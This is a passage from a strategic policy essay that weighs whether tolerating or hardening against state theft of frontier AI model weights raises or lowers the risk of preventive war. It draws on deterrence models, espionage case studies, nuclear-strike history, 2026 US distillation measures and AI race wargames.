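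Powell's condition that power must not shift too fast for bargaining to keep up gives a way to compare the two effects. Suppose the trailing state expects the leader's chance of winning a war to rise by 40 percentage points over two years, or 5 points a quarter, and negotiators can handle at most 6 points a quarter. If theft halves the shift to 20 points without speeding up the race, power shifts by only 2.5 points a quarter, and peace is easier to keep. But if theft also speeds up the race so that the shift takes eight months, power shifts by 7.5 points a quarter, and a bargain that would have held without theft fails. With these figures, theft makes bargaining easier as long as the 20-point shift takes more than a year.

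## Whether hidden theft is safer than visible sabotage

The worry about tight security is that a rival who can no longer steal model weights will turn to sabotage or missiles. Supporters of tight security can reply that sabotage is much more likely to be punished than theft, which usually isn't. A victim may never notice that someone has copied a file, or may not know whom to blame. Threats of punishment therefore do little to discourage theft, so a developer has to rely on its security. But the victim of an attack on a data centre will notice the damage, look for a culprit and probably hit back. If fear of retaliation already keeps a state from sabotage, that fear will be just as strong after the state loses access to the weights, so it may do nothing.

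Suppose the trailing state would lose 100 if the leader retaliated. If it steals, there is a 10% chance that the leader finds out, blames it and retaliates, so its expected loss is 10. If it commits sabotage, the chance is 70% and the expected loss is 70. A state that values a stolen model at 40 and successful sabotage at 60 will steal if it can and otherwise do nothing. A more worried state that values sabotage at 80 will still prefer to steal, for a net gain of 30 instead of 10, but it will turn to sabotage if tight security prevents theft. Tight security is therefore safer against a moderately worried rival than against a very worried one.

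The argument depends on retaliation being much less likely after theft than after sabotage, and these figures are invented. The real gap depends on how often victims notice each kind of operation and whether they can tell who carried it out.

### Retaliation when the culprit is uncertain

In 2010 William Lynn, then the American deputy defence secretary, said that a missile "comes with a return address" but a computer virus generally does not. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) uses a mathematical model to show how this difference affects deterrence.

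In the model, several potential attackers face one defender. At most one of them gets an opportunity to attack and decides whether to take it. The defender sees only a signal, which represents all its evidence, such as which systems the intruder targeted and the style of the code. The defender can make three kinds of mistake: seeing an attack that never happened (a false alarm), missing a real one (a detection failure), or blaming the wrong party (misidentification).

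The defender then chooses whether to retaliate, and against whom. Retaliating is worth y to the defender if the target is guilty and y − 1 if the target is innocent, so it retaliates only if it thinks the chance that a suspect is guilty is above 1 − y. If y is 0.25, the defender must be more than 75% sure. An attacker weighs its gain from attacking against how much attacking raises its risk of retaliation.

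The main result is that attackers embolden one another, even if none of them cares what the others do. When one attacker becomes more aggressive, the defender suspects it more after any attack and the others less. The others then run less risk, so they attack more often too.

To illustrate with invented figures, suppose China and Russia have equally many opportunities to attack the United States, and each takes half of them. Evidence pointing to China turns up after 80% of Chinese attacks and 20% of Russian ones, and there are no false alarms. When that evidence appears, China is 80% likely to be guilty, so the United States retaliates if it requires 75% confidence. If Russia starts taking 80% of its opportunities, the same evidence makes China only 71% likely to be guilty, and the United States holds back. China could then take up to 60% of its own opportunities before the United States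 was confident enough to retaliate again.

Many intelligence services would like a copy of the best American model, so each country's thefts make the others' somewhat harder to trace. In *A Potent-but-Patient Approach to Cyber-Deterrence* (2019), the same three researchers imagine someone stealing the plans for a new fighter jet from an American contractor. The evidence points to China, but other states could easily have planted it. In *The Case for a Cyber Deterrence Plan that Works*, they warn that retaliating harshly after every attack while watching only China and Russia would tempt other adversaries to attack, might punish the wrong party and could escalate disastrously.

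Some states disguise their cyberattacks as another state's. According to American authorities, Russian military intelligence used North Korean internet addresses when it attacked the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics. In the model, the best state to imitate is one that attacks often and whose attacks are easy to detect and identify. China's reputation makes it an attractive state to imitate, which makes Chinese denials more believable.

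Sabotage probably has fewer suspects than theft. Almost any state could use a stolen model, but only a state that feared being left behind would have much reason to wreck an AI project. There could still be several such states, and one of them might sabotage an American project expecting the United States to blame China.

Better detection can weaken deterrence. In one of Baliga and colleagues' examples, Iran misses a third of Israeli attacks. It then learns to detect them all, but the ones it used to miss look like Saudi attacks. Iran can no longer trust its evidence against Saudi Arabia, so it stops retaliating on that evidence, and Saudi Arabia attacks more often. That makes the evidence against Israel less reliable too. In the end Iran never retaliates, and both countries attack at every opportunity, up from 80% of opportunities for Israel and 50% for Saudi Arabia. An AI developer could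 weaken deterrence in the same way if it detected more thefts but couldn't identify the thieves. Detecting more thefts would strengthen deterrence if the developer could always identify the thieves in the newly detected cases.

Milder ways of retaliating can also weaken deterrence, because a defender with doubts may choose them instead of harsher ones. A leader that answers theft with sanctions is less likely to start a war over it, but it may also make theft less risky. If the leader would otherwise have done nothing, however, even mild retaliation adds to the thief's risk.

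The model has two limits when applied to stolen weights. It assumes that no attacker is affected by what the others do, although a state whose rival has stolen frontier AI weights has more reason to steal them too. It also gives each attacker only one kind of attack, so it cannot show whether a state that can no longer steal would turn to sabotage.

### How long spies go unnoticed

*M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that in the cases Google's security company Mandiant investigated in 2025, intruders stayed in a network for a median of 14 days before anyone detected them, up from 11 the year before. For espionage, the median was 122 days. Mandiant (2026) attributes the overall rise largely to long-term espionage and to North Koreans working in foreign companies' IT departments.

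These figures probably understate how long spies go unnoticed, because they leave out undiscovered intrusions. In nearly half of Mandiant's cases, someone outside the organisation noticed the intrusion before the victim did.

*Another BRICKSTORM* (Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues, 2025) describes a campaign in which intruders stayed undetected for 393 days on average, much longer than the median. Groups with suspected links to China broke into American technology companies, law firms and other businesses. They read the emails of key employees and, in multiple cases, downloaded collections of the victim's own computer code. In several cases they had already removed their software, and investigators found it only in old backups. Mandiant's chief technology officer told Bloomberg Government that the main group had been the most prevalent adversary in the United States for several years (*‘Most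 Prevalent’ Chinese Hackers Target Tech, Law Firms*, 2025).

An intruder who stayed that long inside an AI company might copy a model and then its successor. But weights may be harder to steal unnoticed than emails or code, because the files are so large. A developer that watches its outgoing traffic closely might therefore detect a theft of weights much sooner than Mandiant's figures suggest.

Even when a theft is detected, the victim may not retaliate. In the early 2000s, hackers took Army helicopter specifications, the Air Force's flight-planning software and designs for a NASA Mars orbiter from American networks, in a campaign later named Titan Rain. The United States did not retaliate. Kellogg Insight's *How Governments Can Better Defend Themselves Against Cyberattacks* attributes this to the difficulty of identifying the attacker. That is probably not the only reason, because spying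 is so common that governments may let a theft pass even when they know who did it.

This evidence supports the first claim in the argument for hardening, that threats deter theft poorly. The second claim, that sabotage is too visible to get away with, is weaker.

### Sabotage that looks like bad luck

Stuxnet made centrifuges at Iran's enrichment plant fail for more than a year. According to Baliga and colleagues, the Iranians at the time blamed faulty parts, incompetent engineers or saboteurs among their own people. European security researchers found the cause after the program had spread to computers worldwide.

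An AI developer may be even easier to fool. Engineers know roughly how often a centrifuge should break down, but nobody knows in advance exactly how good a new model will be. If it disappoints, its developers may blame the data or their own methods. Suppose disguise cuts the chance of retaliation for sabotage in the earlier example from 70% to 20%. Sabotage worth 60 then brings a net gain of 40, while theft brings 30. A state that had to choose between them would prefer sabotage even when the weights were easy to steal, so tolerating theft would not prevent the sabotage.

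However, the need to stay hidden limits what a saboteur can do. A series of small failures may set a project back by months without anyone suspecting an attack. But a state that thinks its rival is weeks from a decisive advantage has to stop the project at once, and a sudden stop will attract an investigation. Disguise therefore helps the saboteur most when the rival is still far from that advantage.

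Even obvious sabotage may be hard to trace. In their reply to critics of MAIM in AI Frontiers, Dan Hendrycks and Adam Khoja argue that the threat of sabotage can deter a superintelligence project even if no one can tell who was responsible. If they are right, a saboteur can achieve its aim without claiming credit, and has good reason to stay anonymous to avoid retaliation. The argument for hardening assumes that saboteurs usually fail to stay anonymous.

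Stuxnet shows that sabotage can stay hidden for a long time, but we can't tell from one case how often that happens. Theft is probably easier to hide than a physical attack or sabotage that causes a sudden breakdown, but it may be hardly any easier to hide than slow tampering through a computer network.

### When a spy can become a saboteur

Network sabotage and spying begin in much the same way, with an intruder gaining access to the network. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, notes that a victim can hardly distinguish a campaign meant to cause damage from one meant only to collect information. He also expects that, for the most part, it will remain easy for spies to use their access to cause damage if their orders change.

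A leading state that tolerates intruders because it can live with theft therefore also leaves them a means of sabotage. How serious this is depends on what they can reach. Someone who controls the training computers may be able to both steal a model and spoil the next training run, while someone who can only copy a finished model cannot interfere with that run. Access to one company can also help intruders reach others. Yoder and colleagues point out that the businesses targeted in the BRICKSTORM campaign were valuable partly as a way into their customers' systems.

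An intruder can alarm the leader more than a stolen file, because the leader may not know whether the intruder came to steal or to sabotage. Suppose the leader finds an intruder in its training systems during a crisis. It may simply shut off the access if it assumes the aim was theft. But if it assumes that sabotage is about to begin, it has a motive to attack first, even if the rival wanted only a copy of the model.

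AI may both help and hinder defenders. Lohn suggests that they might capture an AI agent that a rival had sent into their network, and question or test it to learn what it was meant to do. That would offer little reassurance if the rival could easily replace the agent with a more aggressive one, and Lohn thinks defenders should assume it could. He also expects AI to make intrusions faster. If a state could break in and do damage within hours, it would have less need to place anyone inside beforehand, so expelling its spies would protect the victim less.

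For now, security that keeps out spies would also keep out many saboteurs. A frightened rival would have fewer ways to act, and the remaining physical attacks would be easier to trace and more likely to bring retaliation. This is the best reason to think the rival would do nothing. But if it acted anyway, it would have to use more violent means, which is the danger Delaney has in mind when he advises supporters of MAIM not to pursue SL5.

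Hendrycks and Khoja, who share some of this concern, suggest in AI Frontiers that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models. They don't estimate how likely this is. Russia would have to decide that living with an American lead was worse than risking nuclear war, and shutting its spies out of a few companies might not convince it of that.

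### When the leader does not know

A theft that nobody discovers gives the leader no reason to attack, and the thief may feel safer because it knows it has the weights. If espionage against AI companies stays hidden as long as espionage does elsewhere, both sides could remain calm for months.

During those months, however, the leader plans around a lead it no longer has. Suppose Washington believes it is a year ahead, while Beijing is using a stolen copy of a month-old model. In a dispute over Taiwan, Washington might demand concessions that only a much weaker rival would make. Beijing might refuse because it knows the gap is small, and Washington might mistake the refusal for a bluff.

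Beijing could correct the mistake by revealing its copy, but that would expose the theft and help the Americans stop the next one. It would have another reason to keep quiet. Jason Ross Arnold, a critic of MAIM, argues in AI Frontiers that states have reason to understate their progress, because a rival that thinks they are behind is less likely to sabotage them. If Beijing stayed silent, its stolen model could reassure its own leaders but could not make Washington more cautious.

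Discovering a theft late can be a shock, especially if the victim cannot tell what it has lost. Kutscher notes that companies typically keep their network logs for 90 days. Intrusions in the BRICKSTORM campaign lasted 393 days on average, so a company with such logs would have no record of the first ten months. For this reason, Yoder and colleagues often could not establish how the intruders had got in. A government that found a similar intrusion at an AI company might have to assume that the thief had copied every model the company had trained in that time.

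If a leader that had thought it was safely ahead discovered the theft, it would suddenly have to revise its estimate of the rival, although the balance had changed months earlier. It might also wonder which of the rival's recent decisions had depended on the stolen model.

But the delay can also reduce the leader's motive to attack, because by then the stolen model may be out of date, or the thief may already have built something better with it.

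Companies may also discover thefts one after another. Google expected companies to keep finding traces of the BRICKSTORM campaign for at least two years, according to Gizmodo's *Google Warns That China-Linked Malware Will Haunt Networks for Years*. If AI companies had a similar experience, they could keep discovering old thefts long after the rival had stopped stealing, and each might look like a new provocation.

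### Suspicion without proof

A leader can also react to someone else's attack as if a rival had made it. In 1998 the US Defense Department discovered someone taking sensitive data from military networks. The United States was preparing for possible military action in Iraq over weapons inspections, and the intrusions seemed to come from Abu Dhabi. Investigators first blamed Iraq, and the United States sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi. The culprits turned out to be three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel, as Baliga and colleagues recount.

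The intruders happened to break in when Washington already expected trouble from Iraq. In the model, too, the defender decides whom to blame based partly on the evidence and partly on how likely it already thought each suspect was to attack. In an AI race, an American government that was sure China wanted its weights might need little evidence to conclude that China had taken them.

False accusations also weaken deterrence. Suppose the leader would punish its rival 70% of the time after sabotage, but also 30% of the time when the rival had done nothing. Sabotage then raises the rival's risk of punishment by only 40 percentage points. If retaliation still does 100 units of harm, sabotage adds 40 units of expected harm, so a rival that values sabotage at 60 has a reason to attack. Without false accusations, sabotage would add 70 units and the rival would hold back. Baliga and colleagues find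 that, for the same reason, reducing false alarms always strengthens deterrence.

Even honest progress by a rival could raise suspicion of theft. Arnold notes that DeepSeek's R1 surprised senior officials in both the Biden and Trump administrations, partly because it used better methods. If a Chinese company suddenly matched the best American model, Washington might not know whether the company had relied on original research, distillation or stolen weights. Distillation would make this especially hard to determine, because a distilled model may closely resemble the original.

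Arnold worries mainly about a wider version of this problem, in which states under MAIM misread how close a rival is to a decisive advantage. Washington might, for example, see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud computing service, mistake it for a superintelligence project, and sabotage it. It might also miss a new model design and act too late. If a breakthrough seemed close, waiting for better evidence could look more dangerous than attacking on poor evidence.

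Spying is one way to improve the evidence, but Arnold warns that there is "a fine line" between spying on a rival to follow its progress and stealing its secrets to overtake it. He also thinks China can currently spy more easily, because American companies are less secure and Chinese companies work closely with a government that faces few limits on counterintelligence. Outsiders can learn something from the many models that Chinese developers release openly, but the United States may still be more likely than China to misjudge how far ahead it is.

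Hendrycks and Khoja reply in AI Frontiers that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs raise the risk of conflict in any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. That is a fair defence of their proposal, but they concede that governments may attack on bad intelligence. They also think states would usually have time to react, since in most projections self-improving AI systems take months to years to reach superintelligence. A state with that much time could check whether a suspected theft was real before responding, provided it noticed the acceleration early.

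They want states to agree on ways to verify what is happening in each other's data centres, including inspections that AI systems would help carry out. Such checks could give a trailing state some of the warning it now gets from spies, without giving it a copy of the weights. Arnold objects that the necessary tools do not yet exist and may not arrive until AI has passed the thresholds they are meant to detect. Hendrycks and Khoja consider the early work on these tools promising, but expect states to adopt them only under pressure.

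## How states have responded to leaks and to rivals' advances

No developer or government has publicly confirmed that a state has stolen a frontier model's weights, and no nuclear power has attacked another to stop an AI project. Evidence about whether rivals would strike therefore has to come from other cases. Governments have bombed nuclear programmes, sabotaged a rival that was stealing their technology, and responded to the copying of AI models with milder measures. People have also simulated AI races in games. None of these cases combines nuclear-armed rivals, a stolen frontier model and a real belief that the model would bring a decisive advantage.

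### Attacks on nuclear programmes

Nuclear weapons are the closest precedent for a technology that governments expected to make whoever acquired it far more powerful. Building them also takes large facilities that a rival can find and bomb. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* counts more than a dozen times since 1941 that a state attacked nuclear facilities or materials in a country that had no nuclear weapons.

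Most of these attacks took place in wars that had begun for other reasons. The Allies attacked a heavy water plant in German-occupied Norway several times, Iran and Iraq bombed each other's reactors in the 1980s, and the United States bombed Iraqi nuclear sites in 1991. Attacks outside a full-scale war are much rarer. Israel destroyed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, and the United States struck Iraqi sites in 1993 and, with Britain, in 1998. In June 2025, Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites, and the United States joined nine days later. Iran retaliated by firing missiles at Israel and at an American base in Qatar, but it had no nuclear weapons to threaten either country with.

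Governments have also considered attacks they did not carry out. In the early 1960s the Kennedy administration discussed using tactical nuclear weapons or Taiwanese saboteurs against China's nuclear programme. The United States considered bombing North Korea's in 1994, until a diplomatic bargain ended the crisis for a time. In the 1980s Indira Gandhi approved plans to destroy Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta, but India called off the raid at the last minute. Kahuta used centrifuge designs that the engineer A. Q. Khan had stolen while working in the Netherlands. The Dutch never thought of bombing the plant, but India did because it feared the bomb Pakistan would build there. A state that leads in AI and has its model stolen would be both the victim of the theft and the state most threatened by the result.

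Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, collected every case between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered doing so, and tested what made such attacks more likely. The risk was higher when the two states had fought each other before, when the state with the nuclear programme was highly autocratic, and when their foreign policies diverged. The estimated effect of past fighting is nearly three times its standard error (2.845 against 1.006), so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Fox and colleagues got the same result in 2020 when they reran the analysis with the original data and code, which rules out a calculation error but does not test the theory on new cases.

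In an earlier version of the study, Fuhrmann and Kreps concluded that the prospect of retaliation or international condemnation did not deter attackers, who accepted serious consequences when a programme seemed threatening enough. Fuhrmann gives these consequences more weight in a later chapter. Washington held back from bombing China and North Korea partly because it expected the military consequences to be too severe, and Indian officials worried that the world would condemn a raid on Kahuta. The two accounts may differ because the study counts attacks that a government only considered, and a state can be frightened enough to plan an attack but still decide that the consequences would be too serious.

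If the same conditions apply to AI, the leading state is more likely to attack than its rival. The United States and China fought each other in Korea, and their foreign policies diverge. China's government is also highly autocratic, so a Chinese project meets all three conditions and an American one only two. According to Fuhrmann, every country without nuclear weapons that suffered such an attack was undemocratic. But only Israel, the United States and Britain are on his list as attacking outside a full-scale war, so the pattern may be due in large part to the enemies those three countries happened to have.

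The attackers also chose easy targets. Iraq and Syria each had one main facility, and neither was about to build a weapon. Fuhrmann expected an attack on Iran to be harder because it would have to destroy several sites. Civilian status gave little protection. Iraq's reactor was officially for peaceful use and open to international inspectors, and the Iranian site that Iraq bombed was meant to be a power station. Data centres may be no safer. In March 2026, during its conflict with the United States, Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. That weakens the idea that custom protects data centres, at least in wartime, though neither the Emirates nor Bahrain has nuclear weapons of its own.

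A more serious difficulty in applying this record to the United States and China is that both have nuclear weapons. Fuhrmann and Kreps studied only targets without them, so their results cannot show how much a nuclear arsenal protects its owner. Fuhrmann's chapter lists the few cases in which a state attacked, or thought of attacking, the nuclear facilities of a country that already had the bomb:

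| Period | Possible attacker | Target | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950s | United States | Soviet Union | Some American elites called for strikes, but none took place |
| 1969 | Soviet Union | China | Moscow seriously considered a strike during a border crisis |
| After the 1981 raid on Iraq | Libya | Israel | Iraq and the Soviet Union showed little interest in helping |
| 1991 | Iraq | Israel | Iraq fired Scud missiles, which fell far from the reactor |

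Only Iraq attacked, and it was already at war with the United States and its allies. Of these cases, the American debate most resembles the AI dilemma, because Soviet spies had helped Moscow build its bomb by stealing American designs. The Soviet Union's restraint in 1969 may be stronger evidence, because China had tested its first weapon only five years earlier and its small arsenal could have done far less damage than China's could today. These cases are too few for a reliable estimate, but they suggest that a nuclear-armed state would attack only if it feared its rival's AI far more than most attackers have feared a nuclear programme.

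### Attacking to keep a monopoly

RAND researchers have asked how the same pressures would apply to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match or exceed human performance across a broad range of tasks. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) examined three scenarios in which these pressures might lead to war. They judged the absolute probability of war to be low, but thought a state was more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one. A later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same conclusions.

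Their ranking supports the opponents of tolerating theft. The case for tolerating it rests on the fear that a trailing state will attack to prevent a monopoly, which the RAND researchers consider less likely than a leading state attacking to keep one. Theft could provoke the leader's attack, because it would be one of the quickest ways to end a monopoly. A plausible reason for the ranking is that a state with AGI would also have better weapons and defences, so it would lose less by attacking. In the earlier worked example, theft prevented war when either state would lose 25 by attacking. If AI reduced the leader's loss to 15, the leader would attack after the theft, because its motive was 20.

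Good security might only delay the end of the leader's monopoly. If the trailing state could build AGI by itself a year later, the leader would have the same motive to strike as that year ran out. Security would change the outcome only if the leader used the extra time to reach an agreement or to become so strong that it no longer feared its rival. But the trailing state's original fear was that the leader would become that strong.

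Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, quotes the RAND framework's four variables: the nature of the expected shift in power, how well preventive action would work, its costs, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. The last includes the fear that a stronger rival will make excessive demands without going to war. Theft could make conflict seem more inevitable to the victim, especially if it broke an agreement or came during a crisis. But governments expect their rivals to spy on them, so many would probably learn little about a rival's intentions from one more theft.

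The RAND researchers expect the risk of attack to be highest if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, that the change will be rapid, and that the first state to develop it will keep its advantage. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks the danger therefore depends on whether national leaders come to take powerful AI seriously. This makes warning them awkward, because a government that understood the technology could prepare for it but might also be more willing to attack. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Brundage similarly warns that a state may feel an overwhelming "imperative to strike first" if it believes a rival is close to neutralising its nuclear deterrent.

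These conclusions rest on reasoning about scenarios, because there are no past AGI races to study. The estimate that war is unlikely could be wrong if governments badly misjudged the technology. The ranking of the two dangers is probably more reliable because it depends less on how frightened governments become, though it assumes that AGI makes its owner stronger in war.

### A theft answered with sabotage

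The United States has responded to technology theft with sabotage before. In 1981 and 1982 Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB officer code-named Farewell, gave French intelligence thousands of documents about the Soviet programme for acquiring Western technology. They showed what the Soviets had obtained, what they still wanted and which officers were collecting it. President Mitterrand told President Reagan about Vetrov in July 1981, and France expelled 47 Soviet officials in 1983.

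According to Gus Weiss, who worked for the National Security Council and proposed the plan, the United States fed Soviet collectors doctored goods instead of simply closing the routes that the documents exposed. He wrote in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence* in 1996 that altered computer chips ended up in Soviet military equipment, flawed turbines in a gas pipeline, and defective plans in chemical plants and a tractor factory. Vetrov's espionage and the French expulsions are well documented, but the evidence for the damage is weaker because it comes mainly from Weiss, who had reason to present his plan as a success.

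The best-known part of the story, an alleged explosion on a Siberian gas pipeline in 1982, is also the least certain. Thomas Reed, a former secretary of the US Air Force, wrote in 2004 that sabotaged control software had caused an enormous explosion there. Former Soviet officials have disputed this, and nobody has produced independent evidence that it happened. Even if the pipeline never exploded, Weiss's account would still be a precedent for responding to theft with sabotage.

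The Farewell case is a form of tolerated theft that neither side of the AI debate usually considers. The United States left some routes for theft open because it could use them to harm the Soviet Union. The theft did not lead to open attack, partly because sabotage let the United States retaliate in a way the Soviet Union might never notice. Similarly, if the American government found a spy in an AI laboratory, it might let the spy take a model with hidden flaws before closing the route.

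That possibility weakens the calming effect of theft, because the more a thief relied on its copy to keep up, the more a hidden flaw could hurt it. If the thief later found the flaw, it would learn that it was further behind than it had thought and that its rival had attacked it.

The stakes were lower in the 1980s than they might be in an AI race. The Soviet Union was trying to narrow a broad lag in electronics and industry, and no single stolen item threatened to make it dominant or leave the United States defenceless. The case shows that one nuclear power may quietly sabotage another over theft, but not that Washington would limit itself to sabotage if it expected to lose a decisive advantage because of the stolen technology.

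### How Washington responded in 2026

American policy in 2026 is more recent evidence, although it concerns distillation and the fear that adversaries will gain access to powerful models. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, traces the main steps up to July. In April, a White House memorandum described the distillation of American models as a national security concern. In June, the Commerce Department issued a directive that led Anthropic to suspend access to its Fable and Mythos models. Anthropic restored access on 1 July, after the department lifted its restrictions.

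Later that month the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, announced an investigation into Chinese theft of intellectual property. The investigation could lead to sanctions. The announcement followed speculation that Moonshot AI had trained its Kimi K3 model using American companies' technology. In September the NSA, CISA and the FBI issued their joint warning about distillation. Townsend (2026) reported the warning in *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*, whose summary calls distillation an "attack" on a model.

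Companies have taken their own measures. In June OpenAI suspended developers linked to Alibaba whom it suspected of distillation, and Anthropic wrote to the Senate Banking Committee to accuse Alibaba of distilling Claude through about 25,000 fraudulent accounts. Google allows customers in Hong Kong and Singapore to use its services if they do not distil its models, while OpenAI and Anthropic restrict access in Hong Kong. The Atlantic Council cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI and Google had supplied Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. The Pentagon lists all three parent companies as likely to have ties to the Chinese military.

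All the measures the US government has announced are legal, commercial or diplomatic. If fear of losing Chinese rare earths can keep Washington from even imposing sanctions, distillation is clearly far from provoking an air strike. The theft of an unreleased model that could automate AI research would alarm officials more, and they might risk more in response. Their behaviour in 2026 is therefore a good guide to how they would react to the theft of a model like today's, but not to how they would react late in the race.

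The June suspension was also a small test of how the trailing state behaves when it loses access to the leader's best models. Nothing in the public record suggests that China considered force. In July, President Xi and other officials used the World AI Conference in Shanghai to present China as a responsible steward of AI. But the suspension was too brief to put China at a lasting disadvantage, and a government that feared for its future would also have good reason to hide that fear at a conference for foreign investors.

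The Atlantic Council compares the market for AI with the market for spyware. When dozens of countries agreed in 2013 to control spyware exports, vendors set up subsidiaries in places with weaker rules. The Israeli firm QuaDream, for example, used a subsidiary abroad to reach European customers after export controls restricted it. Chinese AI companies already use Singapore subsidiaries in much the same way. So under a longer restriction, a trailing state that loses one route to American models will probably look for another before it considers violence. This supports tighter security while other routes remain, but it is less reassuring if the leader closes them all at once.

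### What players did in simulated races

Games can put people in situations that have not yet arisen. The largest set of results comes from *Intelligence Rising*, a role-playing game about a race to build AI with effects on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* draws on 43 games and almost 200 hours of play between September 2020 and July 2024. Four teams usually played the American and Chinese governments and two technology companies. Each turn, they chose how to direct their AI research and took up to two policy actions, some of them secret. A facilitator resolved all the moves together, so a team that feared an attack had to choose its moves before seeing whether one came.

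The facilitators said that in "quite a few games" a trailing government and its allied company attacked to stop the leaders from completing the most advanced AI. Players occasionally used nuclear weapons. Running the game made the facilitators much more worried about military conflict, and they are particularly concerned that a trailing state could attack when its rival is about to deploy the most advanced AI.

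Frequent theft did not reliably prevent these attacks, and players used it alongside sabotage. In the facilitators' example, China and Tencent learn that Alphabet is close to the most advanced AI and launch a cyber operation to halt the project. The same operation would put them in a position to steal the technology if Alphabet succeeded. A team that wants either to stop its rival or to share in its success can therefore break into the network first and choose between theft and sabotage later.

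Early in the games, players spied constantly with little disruption, but a successful theft in the last turn could change the race immediately and often destabilised it. Some thefts led to more cyber or military attacks, while others led the two blocs to negotiate. Sometimes neither side reacted, and both went on to build the most advanced AI. Late thefts were particularly dangerous because one bloc often led in AI research while the other led in hacking. Even when companies and governments pooled their defences, they could not always prevent theft.

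Two other motives for attack would remain even if theft eased the fear of falling behind. In around a third of the most recent games, China acted against Taiwan mainly to gain computing power, and its forces seized the island's chip factories. Stealing a model does not provide chips, and may even make the thief want them more. China also sometimes attacked when two American companies were racing each other and neglecting safety, because it feared what they would build. Having a copy of the leader's current model would not reassure a government that expected the leader to lose control of the next one.

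The players were better informed than the public. At least 39 of the 43 games included people who worked on AI or its governance or were training to do so. But many players joined because they were already worried about AI, and no in-person game took place in China. The Chinese strategies therefore reflect what mostly Western groups expected Beijing to do. The three facilitators also helped design the game, decided the outcomes of players' more inventive moves, and wrote up the results, largely from memory. They had completed their standard record for only 17 of the games.

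The games' rules probably encouraged attacks near the end. Teams won by meeting set conditions, so a team about to lose had little reason to hold back, whereas a real government would have to survive the retaliation. The games are therefore better evidence of which moves informed people think of under pressure than of how often leaders would make them. Theft and sabotage went together in the games, as they did in the Farewell case. The games differ from the nuclear record mainly in how often someone finally attacked.

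## Which security policy leaves both sides least willing to strike

The leading state can choose among four main policies. It can tolerate theft, as it does now. It can harden its security and say nothing about how it intends to use its lead. It can harden its security while trying to convince its rival that it won't use the lead to dominate. Or it can share its models with the rival openly. Tolerating theft depends on whether a developer can let one thief steal its models while stopping the others.

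### Choosing the thief

The argument for tolerating theft applies only to theft by a nuclear-armed rival that might otherwise attack. Theft by a criminal gang or a terrorist group does nothing to keep peace between great powers, and it could help the thieves carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons.

Hendrycks and colleagues want to keep weights away from terrorists and small pariah states while leaving AI projects exposed to sabotage by rival great powers. Physical sabotage is compatible with both aims, because a missile can hit a data centre however secure its networks are. Digital sabotage is less likely to start a war, but it is harder to reconcile with protecting the weights. An intruder who can spoil a training run may also be able to copy the model, and if one state's saboteurs can enter a network, so can any equally skilled thief.

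A policy could also select among thieves by skill. On RAND's scale, the natural way to do this is to stop at SL4, which would leave the weights exposed mainly to leading intelligence agencies that gave the theft top priority. Delaney's advice not to pursue SL5 would have roughly this effect.

A developer could also screen out impatient thieves by limiting how fast data leaves its network. Copying even a file of several terabytes is trivial for someone with unthrottled access, according to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* At one megabyte a second, a three-terabyte model would take about five weeks to copy. An opportunist would probably give up or get caught in that time, but the spies in the BRICKSTORM campaign stayed in their victims' networks for more than a year on average.

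Both China and Russia could still get through these filters. North Korea might too, since it has placed workers in foreign companies' IT departments and an insider doesn't need the skills of a top hacking agency. The filters would also weaken with time. As AI makes hacking easier, criminals may soon manage what only the best agencies can do now.

The leader also cannot control how a thief guards its copy. Suppose three states steal the same model, and each independently has a 10% chance of losing its copy to someone else within a year. The chance that at least one of them does is about 27%. Whoever gets that copy can then remove the model's safeguards, which Patell and Guest note is cheap.

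Leaked research would help fewer actors than leaked weights. RAND considers know-how harder to protect than weights, but it is of little use without the chips to train a large model, which terrorists and most states don't have. A leader that secured its weights would therefore probably still leak research that gave some help to its closest rival and very little to anyone else. That research would help the rival more slowly than a finished model would, though, and a frightened rival might attack rather than wait.

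### Hardening without reassurance

Hardening removes the option of stealing, but a state that has that option may still plan to use force. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, advises the United States to prepare to steal or reverse engineer China's technology if China builds AGI first. It also recommends a scenario exercise on when American leaders might intervene to stop China from building AGI. If Washington were sure it could steal the result, it would have less reason to intervene beforehand, but CNAS wants it to prepare for both theft and intervention.

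If the leading state tightens security without explaining why, it prevents the theft that might have led it to strike. But the trailing state loses its access and has to guess the reason. The leader may only be protecting its companies' property, or it may be preparing to extend its lead in secret, and a cautious government will plan for the second possibility.

Tighter security can also make theft more violent. AI Frontiers warns that if every other method had failed, spies might plan a physical attack to get inside the facility. The raiders might want only the model weights, but the victim would see foreign agents forcing their way into one of its most important sites.

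These dangers come from securing the weights, whereas protecting the data centres against attack makes a strike less likely to work. Frelinger and Mueller and Mazarr both recommend such protection. In the earlier example, theft left the trailing state with a motive of 10 and gave the leader one of 20. Securing the weights would restore the trailing state's expected loss to 60. But if protecting the sites also cut the trailing state's chance of a successful strike from 50% to 15%, its motive would be only 9, and the leader would have none.

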